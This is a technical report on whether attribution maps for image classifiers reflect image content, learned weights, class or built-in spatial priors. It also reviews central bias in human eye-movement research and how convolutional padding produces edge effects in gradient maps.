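# Whether attribution maps for image classifiers reflect image content or built-in spatial priors

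## What an attribution map is and what it can depend on

An attribution map is a heat map that scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it contributed to a classifier's output. Developers use these maps to find out why a classifier chose a label, especially whether it relied on the labeled object or on something else in the image. But a region of the map can be bright for reasons that have little to do with the image, and brightness alone does not show which reasons apply.

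Suppose that a photograph has a bird in the middle, that a classifier labels it "junco" (a small songbird), and that the attribution map is bright in the middle. At least four explanations fit:

- The method gives high scores to the middle of every image, so position alone accounts for the bright patch.
- The map follows visible structure. The bird has sharp outlines and the sky behind it is smooth, so any procedure that marks sharp outlines would mark the bird.
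- The map follows what the network learned. Training produced filters that respond to feathers and beaks, and the map is bright wherever they respond, whichever class the user asks about.
- The bird's pixels are evidence for the class "junco" in this classifier, and the map is bright there because they raised that score.

A user who wants to know why the classifier answered "junco" needs a map that depends on the features the classifier learned. This photograph can't show whether the map does, because the bird, its outlines, the learned features and the middle of the frame are all in the same place. A map may also mix the four, for instance by combining a response to the bird with a faint central glow that appears on every image.

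### The classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. Many classifiers in this field were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

The older of the two common designs is the convolutional network. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes it as a series of layers through which the image passes. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the output of the previous layer and sets negative responses to zero (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU). Some layers then keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. This produces feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly each filter responds at each position. The last few layers combine all positions into class scores. During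 training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct label, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Training changes the weights but not the architecture (the number of layers, the size of the filters, the treatment of the image border), which the designer fixes.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and usually adds a code for the patch's position. Each layer then uses an operation called attention to combine information from all the patches. The position code, which a standard convolutional network doesn't have, gives the transformer an explicit way to treat the middle of the image differently from the edge.

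### How the main maps are made

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proposed the gradient map, the simplest kind of attribution map, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The map shows the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker. For colour images, they kept the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. They justified the map by analogy with a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any one image it is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights.

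Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, applies this to a linear handwritten-digit classifier with no constant terms, so the products add up exactly to the class score. In an image of a 3, nearly all the digit's pixels raise the score for the class "3". In an image of a 6, most pixels lower the score for the class "1".

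Both methods go wrong where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although raising the input from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. The paper proposes integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a straight line from a reference image to the actual image. The reference image, usually a black one, represents the absence of features. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images.

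Layer-wise relevance propagation, from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), treats the class score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it backwards through the network one layer at a time. In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Positive relevance at a pixel means evidence for the class, and negative relevance means evidence against it. Bach and colleagues define the method as a set of constraints that several different rules can satisfy, so it can produce different maps for the same network and image.

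These methods do not all measure the same thing. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) distinguishes two ways a pixel can be important: small changes to it may change the output, or it may account for a large part of the output's numerical value. The paper proves that no map can in general satisfy its formal versions of both for piecewise-linear functions, which include ReLU networks. Two maps of the same decision can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

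*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, rather than the pixels, and averages it over all positions to get one weight per feature map. It then takes the weighted sum of the feature maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. For VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, the map before enlargement is a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels and the map can't show fine detail. Researchers often combine it with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the image and gives a much sharper picture.

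Another group of methods alters the image and records how the classifier's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. In one example the network's answer was "pomeranian" for most positions but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced the single square with random masks. For each mask, they drew a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarged it smoothly to the size of the image, shifted it by a random amount, multiplied the image by it and recorded the class score. The importance of a pixel is the average score over the masks that leave it visible. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, a deeper convolutional network. Because the number of masks is finite, some noise remains in the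 background of the maps. Masking needs only the classifier's outputs, so it applies as readily to a vision transformer as to a convolutional network.

### Four kinds of dependence

All these procedures fit one formula. Srinivas and Fleuret write a map as a function of the network and the input. For the present question it helps to split the network into weights and architecture and to make the class explicit:

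$$M = m(x, w, c, a)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $w$ the weights, $c$ the target class and $a$ the architecture. The letter $m$ stands for the method and its settings, such as the reference image or the size of the masks. A map depends on $x$, $w$, $c$ or $a$ if it changes when that argument changes and the other three stay fixed.

*Image dependence* is the change in the map when the photograph changes but the network and target class stay the same. The *spatial prior* is the part of the map that is the same for every photograph.

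*Weight dependence* is the change in an attribution map when different weights replace the trained ones and the architecture, image and class stay the same. A randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones.

*Class dependence* is the change in the attribution map when the network and image stay the same but the user selects a different class, such as "goldfinch" instead of "junco".

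*Architecture dependence* is the change in the map when the network's structure changes, for instance the way its layers pad the image border. It is harder to isolate because some structural changes, such as changing the number of layers, make the old weights unusable, although changing the padding does not. When the old weights can't be reused, the fair comparison is between networks trained on the same data or between averages over many random sets of weights.

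In these terms, a map that follows position alone has no image dependence. Its fixed pattern can come from the architecture, the training photographs (through the weights) or the attribution method itself. A map that follows only visible structure has image dependence but no weight or class dependence. A map that follows learned features in general has both image and weight dependence, and a map that shows evidence for a class must also have class dependence.

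None of these dependences implies another. For a linear classifier, the gradient map is the list of weights for the target class. Training determines it entirely and, as Srinivas and Fleuret point out, it is identical for every image. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in brightness, depends on the image but involves no trained model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared its output with common attribution maps and found that some of them closely resembled it.

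| Map | New image | New weights | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blob in the centre | same | same | same |
| Edge detector | changes | same | same |
| Gradient, linear classifier | same | changes | changes |
| Gradient times input, linear classifier | changes | changes, but stays zero on black pixels | changes, but stays zero on black pixels |
| Guided backpropagation, deep network | changes | almost the same | almost the same |
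| Grad-CAM, deep network | changes | changes | changes |

An attribution map that outlines a bird in one photograph and a teapot in the next depends on the image, but it may not depend on what the classifier has learned. These two kinds of dependence are easy to confuse, and gradient times input shows how they differ. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value zero, so its score is zero whatever the gradient is. The map has to take the shape of the digit even if the network's weights are random. The same thing happens to a lesser degree in photographs. Adebayo and colleagues replaced several blocks of a network's trained weights with random ones and could still make out a junco in maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients. They add that a map that doesn't depend on the weights may still carry information about the architecture,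 which is useful only to someone whose question is about the architecture.

Class dependence is stronger evidence than image dependence, because maps for two classes can be compared with the photograph, its outlines and the network all held constant. Selvaraju and colleagues used a picture of a cat and a dog together. Grad-CAM marked the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", while guided backpropagation gave two nearly identical pictures. Petsiuk and colleagues used a photograph of two birds in which ResNet50 gave "bird" a score of 100 per cent and "person" 39 per cent. Their "person" map put most of the evidence on the left-hand bird, revealing a mistake by the classifier that an edge detector could not have revealed. But two maps of one image can't show that the maps depend on the image. The linear digit classifier has a different gradient map for each of its ten classes, yet each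 map is the same for every image. A test therefore has to vary the image as well as the class.

A map can depend on the image, the weights, the class and the architecture and still be wrong. For example, if the pixel ranking of a correct map is reversed, the resulting map still changes with all four. The reversed map is not faithful, because a faithful map correctly shows what the classifier's output depends on, whether or not a person would look in the same place.

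### Saliency and baseline

Simonyan and colleagues called their gradient map an "image-specific class saliency map", and the name spread. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map" and several other names for the same kind of object. Grabska-Barwińska uses "saliency map" for unsigned scores and "attribution map" for signed ones, but most of this literature does not make that distinction.

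In vision research, "saliency map" has an older and different meaning: the output of an image saliency model, which predicts where people will look. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) examines neural networks built for that purpose and treats them as a separate subject from the visualisation of classifiers. Records of human eye movements can show whether an image saliency model is right, but not whether an attribution map is, because an attribution map describes the classifier. Below, "attribution map" always means the map of a classifier's output.

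"Baseline" is just as ambiguous. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the input from which integrated gradients starts, and they recommend choosing one for which the network's score is near zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, use the word in the same sense when they call integrated gradients a "baseline attribution method". In an experiment that compares methods, however, a baseline is a simple method that the others should outperform. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), for example, has a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. From here on, this report uses *reference image* for the starting input and *control map* for a competitor made without using the image. The reference image is used to compute the attribution map, while the control map only helps in judging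 that map's score.

### How researchers score a map

One family of scores measures how much the map overlaps with an object. Annotators draw a box around the object, and the score is the share of the map's total attribution inside the box. Selvaraju and colleagues instead kept the cells above 15 per cent of the map's maximum, drew a box around the largest connected patch and compared it with the annotators' box. With VGG-16, their boxes had an error rate of 56.5 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for boxes derived from gradient maps. The pointing game counts a hit if the highest point of the map lies on the object.

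Overlap scores measure how well a map agrees with the annotator. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road under them. A faithful map would mark the road and score lower for it. Maps that highlight the centre also tend to score well, because photographers tend to put objects in the middle. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, always pointing at the centre was right 69.5 per cent of the time on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and 27.7 per cent on COCO, where many images contain several kinds of object. Petsiuk and colleagues list an older attribution method at 65.8 per cent on PASCAL VOC with ResNet50. If the two papers counted hits on the same images, that method did worse than always pointing at the centre, which uses neither the image nor the network.

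Deletion and insertion scores do not require human annotations. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues rank the pixels by the map, set the highest-ranked ones to zero a few at a time, and plot the probability of the class against the fraction removed. A small area under this curve is better because it means that the probability fell early. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. On ResNet50, their own maps scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) gives the usual interpretation, that a high insertion score and a low deletion score indicate a faithful explanation.

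That reading is too generous, in part because the altered images look like nothing in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred starting image because a classifier can mistake an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas for a balloon. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experimental score that separated the artefacts of altered images from a fault in the model or the attribution method. The deletion and insertion scores also favour different shapes of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that as its maps became sharper, deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090 while insertion worsened from 0.402 to 0.340, since a spread-out map restores more of the surrounding information early on. A broad, centred map may score better on insertion for that reason alone.

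These scores also don't remove the advantage of position. If the bird is in the middle of the frame, deleting pixels in the order ranked by a plain central blob also removes the bird first. A related problem is that scattered holes in an image disrupt a network wherever they fall. Grabska-Barwińska addresses this by comparing each map's score with the score of maps that the same method made for other photographs. Those substitute maps keep the method's spatial prior but not the content of the photograph being tested, so the difference between the two scores comes closer to measuring the response to content.

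## Central bias in human gaze and the models that ignore the image

Researchers studying human gaze encountered the problem of spatial bias before those studying classifiers did. People tend to look near the middle of a picture, so a map that marks the middle of every picture predicts their gaze fairly well without using the picture. In *The prominence of behavioural biases in eye guidance*, Tatler and Vincent (2009) built a model from eye-movement habits alone, without access to the image, and it predicted gaze better than popular models that analyse image features.

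When people look at a picture, their eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second (a fixation) and then jump to another (a saccade). Only the fovea, the central part of the retina, gives sharp vision, so where viewers fixate largely determines which details they see. Eye trackers record these fixations, and image saliency models try to predict them.

### How the Itti and Koch model predicts gaze

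Koch and Ullman proposed the most influential image saliency model in 1985, and Itti, Koch and Niebur turned it into a program in 1998. *Eye guidance in natural vision* (Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2011) describes its steps. The program measures luminance (brightness), colour and the orientation of edges across the whole image at several scales. It compares each position with its surroundings, so a red patch scores highly for colour on grass and poorly on a red wall. This produces a contrast map for each feature, and a weighted sum combines these into one saliency map. The model predicts that attention goes first to the highest point on that map. The program then suppresses that point for a while, so that it doesn't keep choosing the same place, and moves to the highest point that remains. Repeating this suppression and selection gives a predicted sequence of fixations.

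The model has no description of objects. A face and a crumpled bag get the same score if their contrasts are the same.

The model's design came from experiments with simple displays. People notice a single red bar among green ones at once, however many green bars there are, and the model selects it in one step. If only the combination of colour and orientation sets the target apart, people need more time as the number of bars grows, and the model needs more steps. Researchers built the model to explain how objects capture attention in such displays, and later applied it to photographs.

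The saliency model does much less well on photographs. A common score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (the ROC area). This is the probability that a randomly chosen fixated location has a higher saliency value than a randomly chosen control location, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tatler and colleagues put the typical score for image saliency at 0.55 to 0.65, and note that even this small advantage over chance can disappear when viewers have a task. The model's predictions are even further off when people move around. In a virtual environment where participants had to avoid some obstacles and walk into others, 15 per cent of their fixations fell on the background, while the model predicted more than 70 per cent.

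### Separating the bias from image features and motor habits

Saliency and gaze may also correlate because both are concentrated in the middle of the image. Photographers tend to put their subjects there, so contrast is often highest there. If people look at the middle for some unrelated reason, any map of contrast will correlate with their fixations. Benjamin Tatler tried to separate these possibilities in *The central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2007).

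*Salient objects dominate the central fixation bias when orienting toward images* (Wolf and Lappe, 2021) summarises Tatler's test of whether image features explain the central bias. Tatler compared pictures whose salient features lay in the centre with pictures whose salient features lay towards the edges. Viewers' tendency to look at the centre was about equally strong for both sets. If viewers had simply been following the features, it would have differed between them.

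Tatler also had to rule out a motor habit. Most experiments begin with a cross in the middle of the screen, and people make short saccades more often than long ones, so their gaze would stay near the middle for a while whatever the picture showed. When he moved the starting marker away from the centre, the first saccades still took gaze towards the centre. Short saccades in arbitrary directions would have left gaze near the marker.

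This shows that neither the layout of features nor short saccades from a central start can be the whole cause of the central bias. Either may still contribute in ordinary experiments, where the photograph, the starting cross and the screen usually have the same centre.

### What Tatler and Vincent's model used

The 2009 model relied on two regularities that earlier experiments had established: people choose nearby targets more often than distant ones, and horizontal saccades are the most common when people look at pictures. Such a model scores every location by how common a saccade of that length and direction is from the viewer's current fixation. For example, a spot a short distance to the left scores higher than one far above. The model needs the current fixation because a length and a direction identify a location only relative to a starting point.

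Tatler and Vincent recorded the eye movements of people viewing natural scenes without a set task. They compared how well a model of eye-movement habits, a saliency map and an edge map distinguished fixated locations from control locations. Both maps were computed at the same resolution over the whole image. The habits alone predicted fixations better than either map, and adding them to a feature-based model improved its predictions considerably.

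Saliency maps typically score between 0.55 and 0.65, so a model could outperform them and still leave most of the variation in gaze unexplained. Tatler and Vincent acknowledged that some researchers using other methods had obtained higher scores for the Itti and Koch map, but argued that their own values were within the usual range.

Their model, which they described as "blind to current visual information", uses no colour, edge, object or face from the picture on the screen. But its statistics on the length and direction of eye movements come from people viewing photographs, so the typical layout of photographs may have shaped them. Each prediction also starts from a fixation that the viewer chose while looking at the picture. If the viewer has just fixated a face, the model gives high scores to the area around it, and the next fixation may well land there because the viewer is still examining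 the face. Tatler and Vincent, in *Systematic tendencies in scene viewing*, had already found periods of local scanning separated by larger moves to new regions.

The saliency and edge maps had no information about where the eye was. Part of the blind model's advantage may therefore come from the current fixation, which carries indirect information about content, and the comparison cannot show how much. For the same reason the result is not a victory of a fixed central blob over a saliency map. A central blob gives one probability for each position, p(x, y), and uses it for every fixation. Clarke, Stainer and colleagues (2017), in *The saccadic flow baseline*, make the difference explicit. They generalise the central bias to the probability of the next fixation given the current one:

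$$p(x_{i+1}, y_{i+1} \mid x_i, y_i)$$

Here $(x_i, y_i)$ is the position of fixation $i$. The formula does not use the image, but the predicted map changes with every fixation.

The later paper *Introducing context-dependent and spatially-variant viewing biases in saccadic models* reports that the mix of saccade lengths and directions varies with scene category and with the eye's position in the frame. A model built from these statistics, which the abstract calls "blind to any visual information", also outperformed well-established saliency models. If the model selects its statistics by scene category, however, it must be given the category, which is information about the image. The study also found that combining these viewing biases with low-level features produced better predictions than the leading saliency models of the time, so the two kinds of information were not interchangeable.

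### Why people look at the middle

*Quantifying center bias of observers in free viewing of dynamic natural scenes* (Tseng, Carmi and colleagues, 2009) lists five candidate causes of central bias. Photographers may centre their subjects. Viewers may choose the middle as a good place to start. Their saccades may be short and begin from a central position. They may prefer to keep their eyes near the middle of the sockets, where they can turn in any direction (the "orbital reserve"). Or the screen may draw gaze to its centre.

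To measure the photographers' contribution, Tseng and colleagues showed 17 people 40 video clips that cut to a new scene every two to four seconds. Five other people rated how close the interesting things were to the centre. The central bias in gaze correlated with those ratings, which seems to conflict with Tatler's finding that the position of salient features made little difference. Wolf and Lappe suggest that video may differ from still pictures, or that the raters may have judged the position of objects, which only loosely matches the position of low-level features. If the second explanation is right, photographers contribute to the bias by centring objects rather than contrast.

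Tatler suggested that the middle is a useful starting position, perhaps because it helps a viewer grasp the general nature of a scene quickly. Evidence on timing suggests this is unlikely to be the full explanation. *The temporal evolution of the central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2016), by Rothkegel and colleagues, describes four experiments in which viewers had to wait before their first saccade. The delay reduced the central bias. Deliberate control over the eyes is strongest in slow saccades, so a deliberate strategy should survive a delay better than an automatic reaction does.

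Wolf and Lappe tested directly for an automatic pull. Eighteen people saw images that each contained one salient object above or below the centre. In different blocks, they had to look at the centre, at the object, or at a cued point halfway between the two. The images appeared to the left or right, at a height that made every correct saccade purely horizontal, and the participants knew this. Any consistent vertical error therefore revealed an unintended pull.

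When participants were told to look at the object, saccades that began 59 to 172 milliseconds after the image appeared landed too close to the image's centre. When they were told to look at the centre, saccades that began 64 to 237 milliseconds after the image appeared landed too close to the object. The bias towards the object was stronger, and it also appeared when people aimed at the halfway point. The errors were small shifts in the whole distribution of landing points. If the object or centre had captured the eye completely on some trials, the landing points would have formed two clusters, but a single cluster fitted better for at least 15 of the 18 participants in every condition.

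The pull towards the centre was thus at least partly involuntary, and it occurred even though the object was the only meaningful thing in the picture. Wolf and Lappe attribute it to an averaging process that sends the eye to the centre of gravity of the image's outline. In a second experiment, 24 people explored images with and without an object. Their gaze went mostly to the object when there was one and otherwise clustered around the image's centre. The central bias is therefore easiest to see where little else attracts the eye.

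*Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display* (2025) reviews mixed evidence on whether the bias arises simply because the motor system brings the eyes back to a comfortable position. In a reading experiment by Vitu and colleagues, the bias persisted when they moved the monitor sideways relative to the reader, which counts against a preference for looking straight ahead. But when other researchers asked viewers to turn their heads relative to their bodies, fixations followed the direction of the head. People also tend to choose eye and head movements that take less effort.

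The review also describes Bindemann's attempt to separate the picture's centre from the screen's. He moved pictures about 3.7 degrees of visual angle to the left or right and placed the starting marker near a corner. The first saccades went towards the displaced picture but fell short of its centre, which suggests that both centres attracted the eye. But his pictures were so large that they always covered the middle of the screen.

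The new experiment in the 2025 paper used smaller pictures on a larger display. Twenty people viewed 360 photographs, each 13.7 degrees wide. A starting marker appeared at one of nine places, followed by a photograph centred 3.4, 6.8 or 10.2 degrees to its left or right. A bias towards the photograph's centre emerged at the first fixation after the photograph appeared and was firmly in place by the second, wherever the photograph was on the display. Ben-Shahar and Mairon (2026), who presented the work at the Vision Sciences Society's annual meeting, add that the distance from the marker affected the strength of the bias. They did not measure how much the screen's centre contributes when the two centres are close together.

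A picture with an irregular outline has more than one possible centre. *Which Geometric Center Drives Center Bias in Free Viewing?* (Wassan-Aklilu and Ben-Shahar, 2026), a poster at the same meeting, reports a pilot and a second experiment in which masks left only a polygon of each scene visible. In the pilot, with 20 people, the first fixation after the starting cue followed the shape of the polygon rather than the centre of the monitor or the content of the scene. Four candidate centres, including the centre of mass and the centre of the smallest enclosing box, predicted that fixation almost equally well. The second experiment, with 25 people, used 13 polygons designed to separate those candidates, and fixations fell closest to the centre of mass of the visible region. Scene content still modulated the effect.

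Although the central fixation bias is largely independent of what the picture shows, these findings mean that it still depends on the picture's boundaries, which the visual system has to find to locate the centre. A central control map already incorporates those boundaries, because the researcher draws it in the picture's own frame.

### Whether image content adds anything

Hayes and Henderson (2020), in *Center bias outperforms image salience but not semantics in accounting for attention*, asked how much of a saliency model's success comes from its central bias. Many such models give higher values to the middle of every image. They tested the Itti and Koch model with added blur; graph-based visual saliency (GBVS), which also works from local differences in features; and attention by information maximisation (AIM), which gives high scores to regions with statistically unusual content. They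 ran each model on 459 photographs and averaged its maps to make a control map for that model. The average keeps the model's preference for certain positions but loses nearly everything specific to one picture.

The researchers then recorded the gaze of 65 people memorising scenes, 50 judging how much they liked them, and 38 searching them for small letters. Each scene stayed on the screen for 12 seconds. For every scene, the researchers computed the squared correlation between a map and the density of fixations, which gives the share of variance the map explains.

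For comparison, Hayes and Henderson used meaning maps. They cut each scene into hundreds of overlapping circular patches and asked people to rate how informative or recognisable each patch was. The raters never saw the whole scene, so their ratings could not favour its middle. Hayes and Henderson then multiplied each meaning map by the saliency model's central bias. The table gives the difference in explained variance, in percentage points, between each map and the central bias alone.

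| Map | Memorising | Judging appeal | Searching for letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itti and Koch with blur | −25.5 | −25.8 | +6.8 |
| GBVS | −8.1 | −13.3 | +4.8 |
| AIM | −33.2 | −32.5 | +5.3 |
| Meaning maps (average) | +9.7 | +10.3 | +10.0 |

In the memorising and judging tasks, the saliency models explained on average 23 points less than their own central biases did. AIM did worst because it has the weakest central bias, so its map depends more on image features. In the search task, all three saliency models did slightly better than their central biases. The letters could be anywhere, so viewers spread their gaze more widely and a central map was less useful. Whether a blind map outperforms a saliency model therefore depends partly on how centred the viewers' gaze is in the particular experiment.

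Image features could still carry information about gaze despite the negative numbers. A sum of two predictors can correlate less well with the outcome than the better predictor alone if the weaker one has too much weight, and this may be true of the full saliency models. If the weights had been fitted to the data, adding features to the central bias could not have lowered the explained variance. Pham, Goetz and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of visual features on fixations while viewing natural scenes*, state that luminance, contrast and edge density remain highly predictive once an analysis accounts for central bias, and cite earlier work by Nuthmann and Einhäuser. Hayes and Henderson's result does mean that a saliency model's raw score cannot be taken as evidence that contrast guides the eye.

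Their trials all began with a cross in the centre, which might have favoured whatever lies in the middle of a scene, including meaningful objects. Peacock, Hayes and Henderson (2020), in *Center Bias Does Not Account for the Advantage of Meaning Over Salience*, changed the viewing conditions to reduce the centre bias. Thirty people each viewed 20 scenes. The starting cross was at a random point on one of two circles around the centre, with radii of 192 and 288 pixels on a display 1,024 pixels wide. Participants had to keep looking at the cross for half a second after the scene appeared, and then explored freely for eight seconds.

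Fixations near the middle were significantly less dense than in an otherwise identical study that used a central cross, but the maps' performance barely changed. Meaning maps explained 40 per cent of the variance and GBVS saliency maps 26 per cent when both included a central bias, compared with 39 and 24 per cent in the earlier study. Meaning maps uniquely explained 16 per cent of the variance, and saliency maps 2 per cent.

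When they also removed the central bias from the maps, meaning explained 33 per cent and saliency 7 per cent. Most of GBVS's predictive power therefore still came from its central bias, because the new procedure had weakened the viewers' bias but not eliminated it. The hardest comparison for meaning set its maps without a central bias against saliency maps that kept theirs. Meaning led by 33 to 26 per cent, but this lead was marginal, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference from slightly below zero to 15 points. For the first fixation, the saliency maps with their central bias had a small lead that was not statistically significant.

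Peacock and colleagues then compared each map with the fixations on its own scene and on the other 19 scenes. This is close to Grabska-Barwińska's method of comparing an attribution map with maps made for other photographs. Meaning maps explained 23 percentage points more variance on their own scene than on the others, and saliency maps explained 12 points more. Both kinds of map therefore reflected the particular scene, but saliency maps did so less.

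Meaning maps show that recognisable things attract gaze, but because they are collections of human judgements, they don't show how a program could find those things in the pixels.

### Prediction in 2025

*Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) presents an image saliency model built on features from CLIP and DINOv2, two large networks already trained for general image recognition. The model computes these features at several image sizes, averages them, and uses a small trained network to turn them into a map of how strongly each place should attract gaze. It then blurs and scales the map, adds a weighted central bias, and converts the result into a probability for every pixel. The weight is adjustable so that the model doesn't double-count the part of the observed bias that centred objects already explain.

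The main score, information gain, measures improvement over a central control map:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 p(x_i \mid I_i) - \log_2 p_{c}(x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of fixation $i$, $I_i$ is the image the person was viewing, $p$ is the model's prediction, and $p_c$ is a density estimated from where people looked on all the other images in the dataset. A model that has learned only the central bias scores about zero. A score of one bit means the model typically gives the fixated position twice the probability that $p_c$ gives it.

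A good model that uses the image now predicts gaze clearly better than a control map that records only where people usually look. Averaged over five collections of eye-tracking data, the new model gained 1.034 bits over the control map when its training included all five. DeepGaze IIE, the previous leader, gained 0.831. The advantage varies a great deal, however. On the CAT2000 collection, the new model gained only 0.522 bits, and UNISAL, a neural network from 2020, gained 0.099, or about 7 per cent more probability than the control map.

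The new model exceeded one standard estimate of how well other viewers' fixations predict a person's gaze, 0.995 bits, although a more generous estimate is 1.515 bits. Kümmerer and colleagues take this as a sign that the lower estimate is no longer adequate, because the model still makes obvious mistakes. For example, it missed a broken circle that attracted viewers in a simple pattern, and it gave too much weight to a dish in the background of another image.

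A model trained on one collection lost more than 40 per cent of its information gain when tested on another from a different experiment. Training on four other collections still left 58 per cent of that loss. Kümmerer and colleagues then kept the image analysis fixed and adjusted fewer than 20 numbers to suit the new collection. These set the shape and weight of the central bias, the importance of different image sizes, the strength of the predicted attraction and the amount of blur. The adjustment recovered 76 per cent of the remaining loss, and about 50 images gave most of the benefit. On one collection, DAEMONS, the gain rose from 0.538 to 1.149 bits.

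The central bias and the weighting of image sizes contributed about equally to the recovery and together accounted for most of it. Much of the loss therefore came from differences between experiments in how people distributed their gaze, rather than a failure to recognise what was in the new pictures. A central bias measured in one laboratory may be a poor control map for data from another.

A single network trained on all five datasets, without separate parameters for each, lost less performance than this transfer problem would suggest. Kümmerer and colleagues suspect that the network detected which dataset each image came from and adjusted its predictions to match. They propose that it could do this by computing a central bias from artefacts that the underlying networks produce at the image border.

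## How network structure produces central and border patterns before any training

Convolutional networks treat the middle of an image differently from its edges even before training. A pixel affects the class score only through the units it feeds. A pixel at the edge feeds fewer units than one in the middle, so its gradient is smaller on average.

### Counting the paths from a pixel to the score

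In a simple example, a convolutional layer with a filter three pixels wide processes an image that is a single row of five pixels. Every weight is one, there is no ReLU, and the score is the sum of the outputs. Each path from a pixel to the score then adds one to that pixel's gradient, so the gradient equals the number of paths.

Without padding, the filter fits into the row in three places: over pixels 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5. It therefore covers the five pixels 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 times, respectively. A second layer fits over the three outputs only once and adds them, so the number of paths from each pixel doesn't change. The middle pixel has three times the influence of the end pixels, although every weight is the same.

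Zero padding adds a zero at each end of the row, so the filter fits in five places. The five pixels now feed 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2 outputs, respectively. With two layers, the number of paths from a pixel to the outputs is the sum of the counts for the first-layer units it feeds. The first pixel feeds units with counts of 2 and 3, so it has 5 paths. The second has 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, and the third has 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.

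Wrap-around (circular) padding joins the ends of the row into a ring, so every pixel feeds three units in each layer and has 3 × 3 = 9 paths.

| Padding | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| Zeros | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 |
| Wrap-around | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 |

Adding layers worsens the shortage of paths at the edge. In a very long row with zero padding, the end pixel has 67 per cent as many paths as an interior pixel after one layer, 56 per cent after two, 48 per cent after three and 43 per cent after four. Each layer also widens the affected zone by one pixel.

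### From path counts to gradient maps

An untrained network has random positive and negative weights, so contributions along different paths can cancel, but the path counts still predict the typical size of the gradient. This argument comes from *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017), which applies it to a single output unit and ignores borders. It works equally well for a zero-padded row.

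Let $g_p(i)$ be the gradient of the score with respect to unit $i$ in layer $p$, where layer 0 is the image. The backward pass computes

$$g_{p-1}(i) = \sum_{a=-1}^{1} w^{p}_{a}\, g_p(i+a)$$

where $w^p_a$ are the three weights of the filter and any term beyond the end of the row is zero. Suppose that the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance $C$. The expected gradient is then zero at every pixel, so signed gradients averaged over many random networks would show no pattern. Squaring the sum produces products of two different weights, which average to zero, and leaves

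$$\mathbb{E}\left[g_{p-1}(i)^2\right] = C\sum_{a=-1}^{1}\mathbb{E}\left[g_p(i+a)^2\right]$$

A convolutional layer uses the same filter at every position, but this doesn't affect the result, because the three terms for any one pixel involve three different weights.

This is the rule for counting paths, apart from the factor $C$. If the gradient at the top is one everywhere, two zero-padded layers give expected squared gradients of $5C^2$, $8C^2$, $9C^2$, $8C^2$ and $5C^2$. The root-mean-square gradient at the edge is therefore √(5/9), or about 75 per cent, of that at the centre. The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues displays absolute values, so it should be darker at the border.

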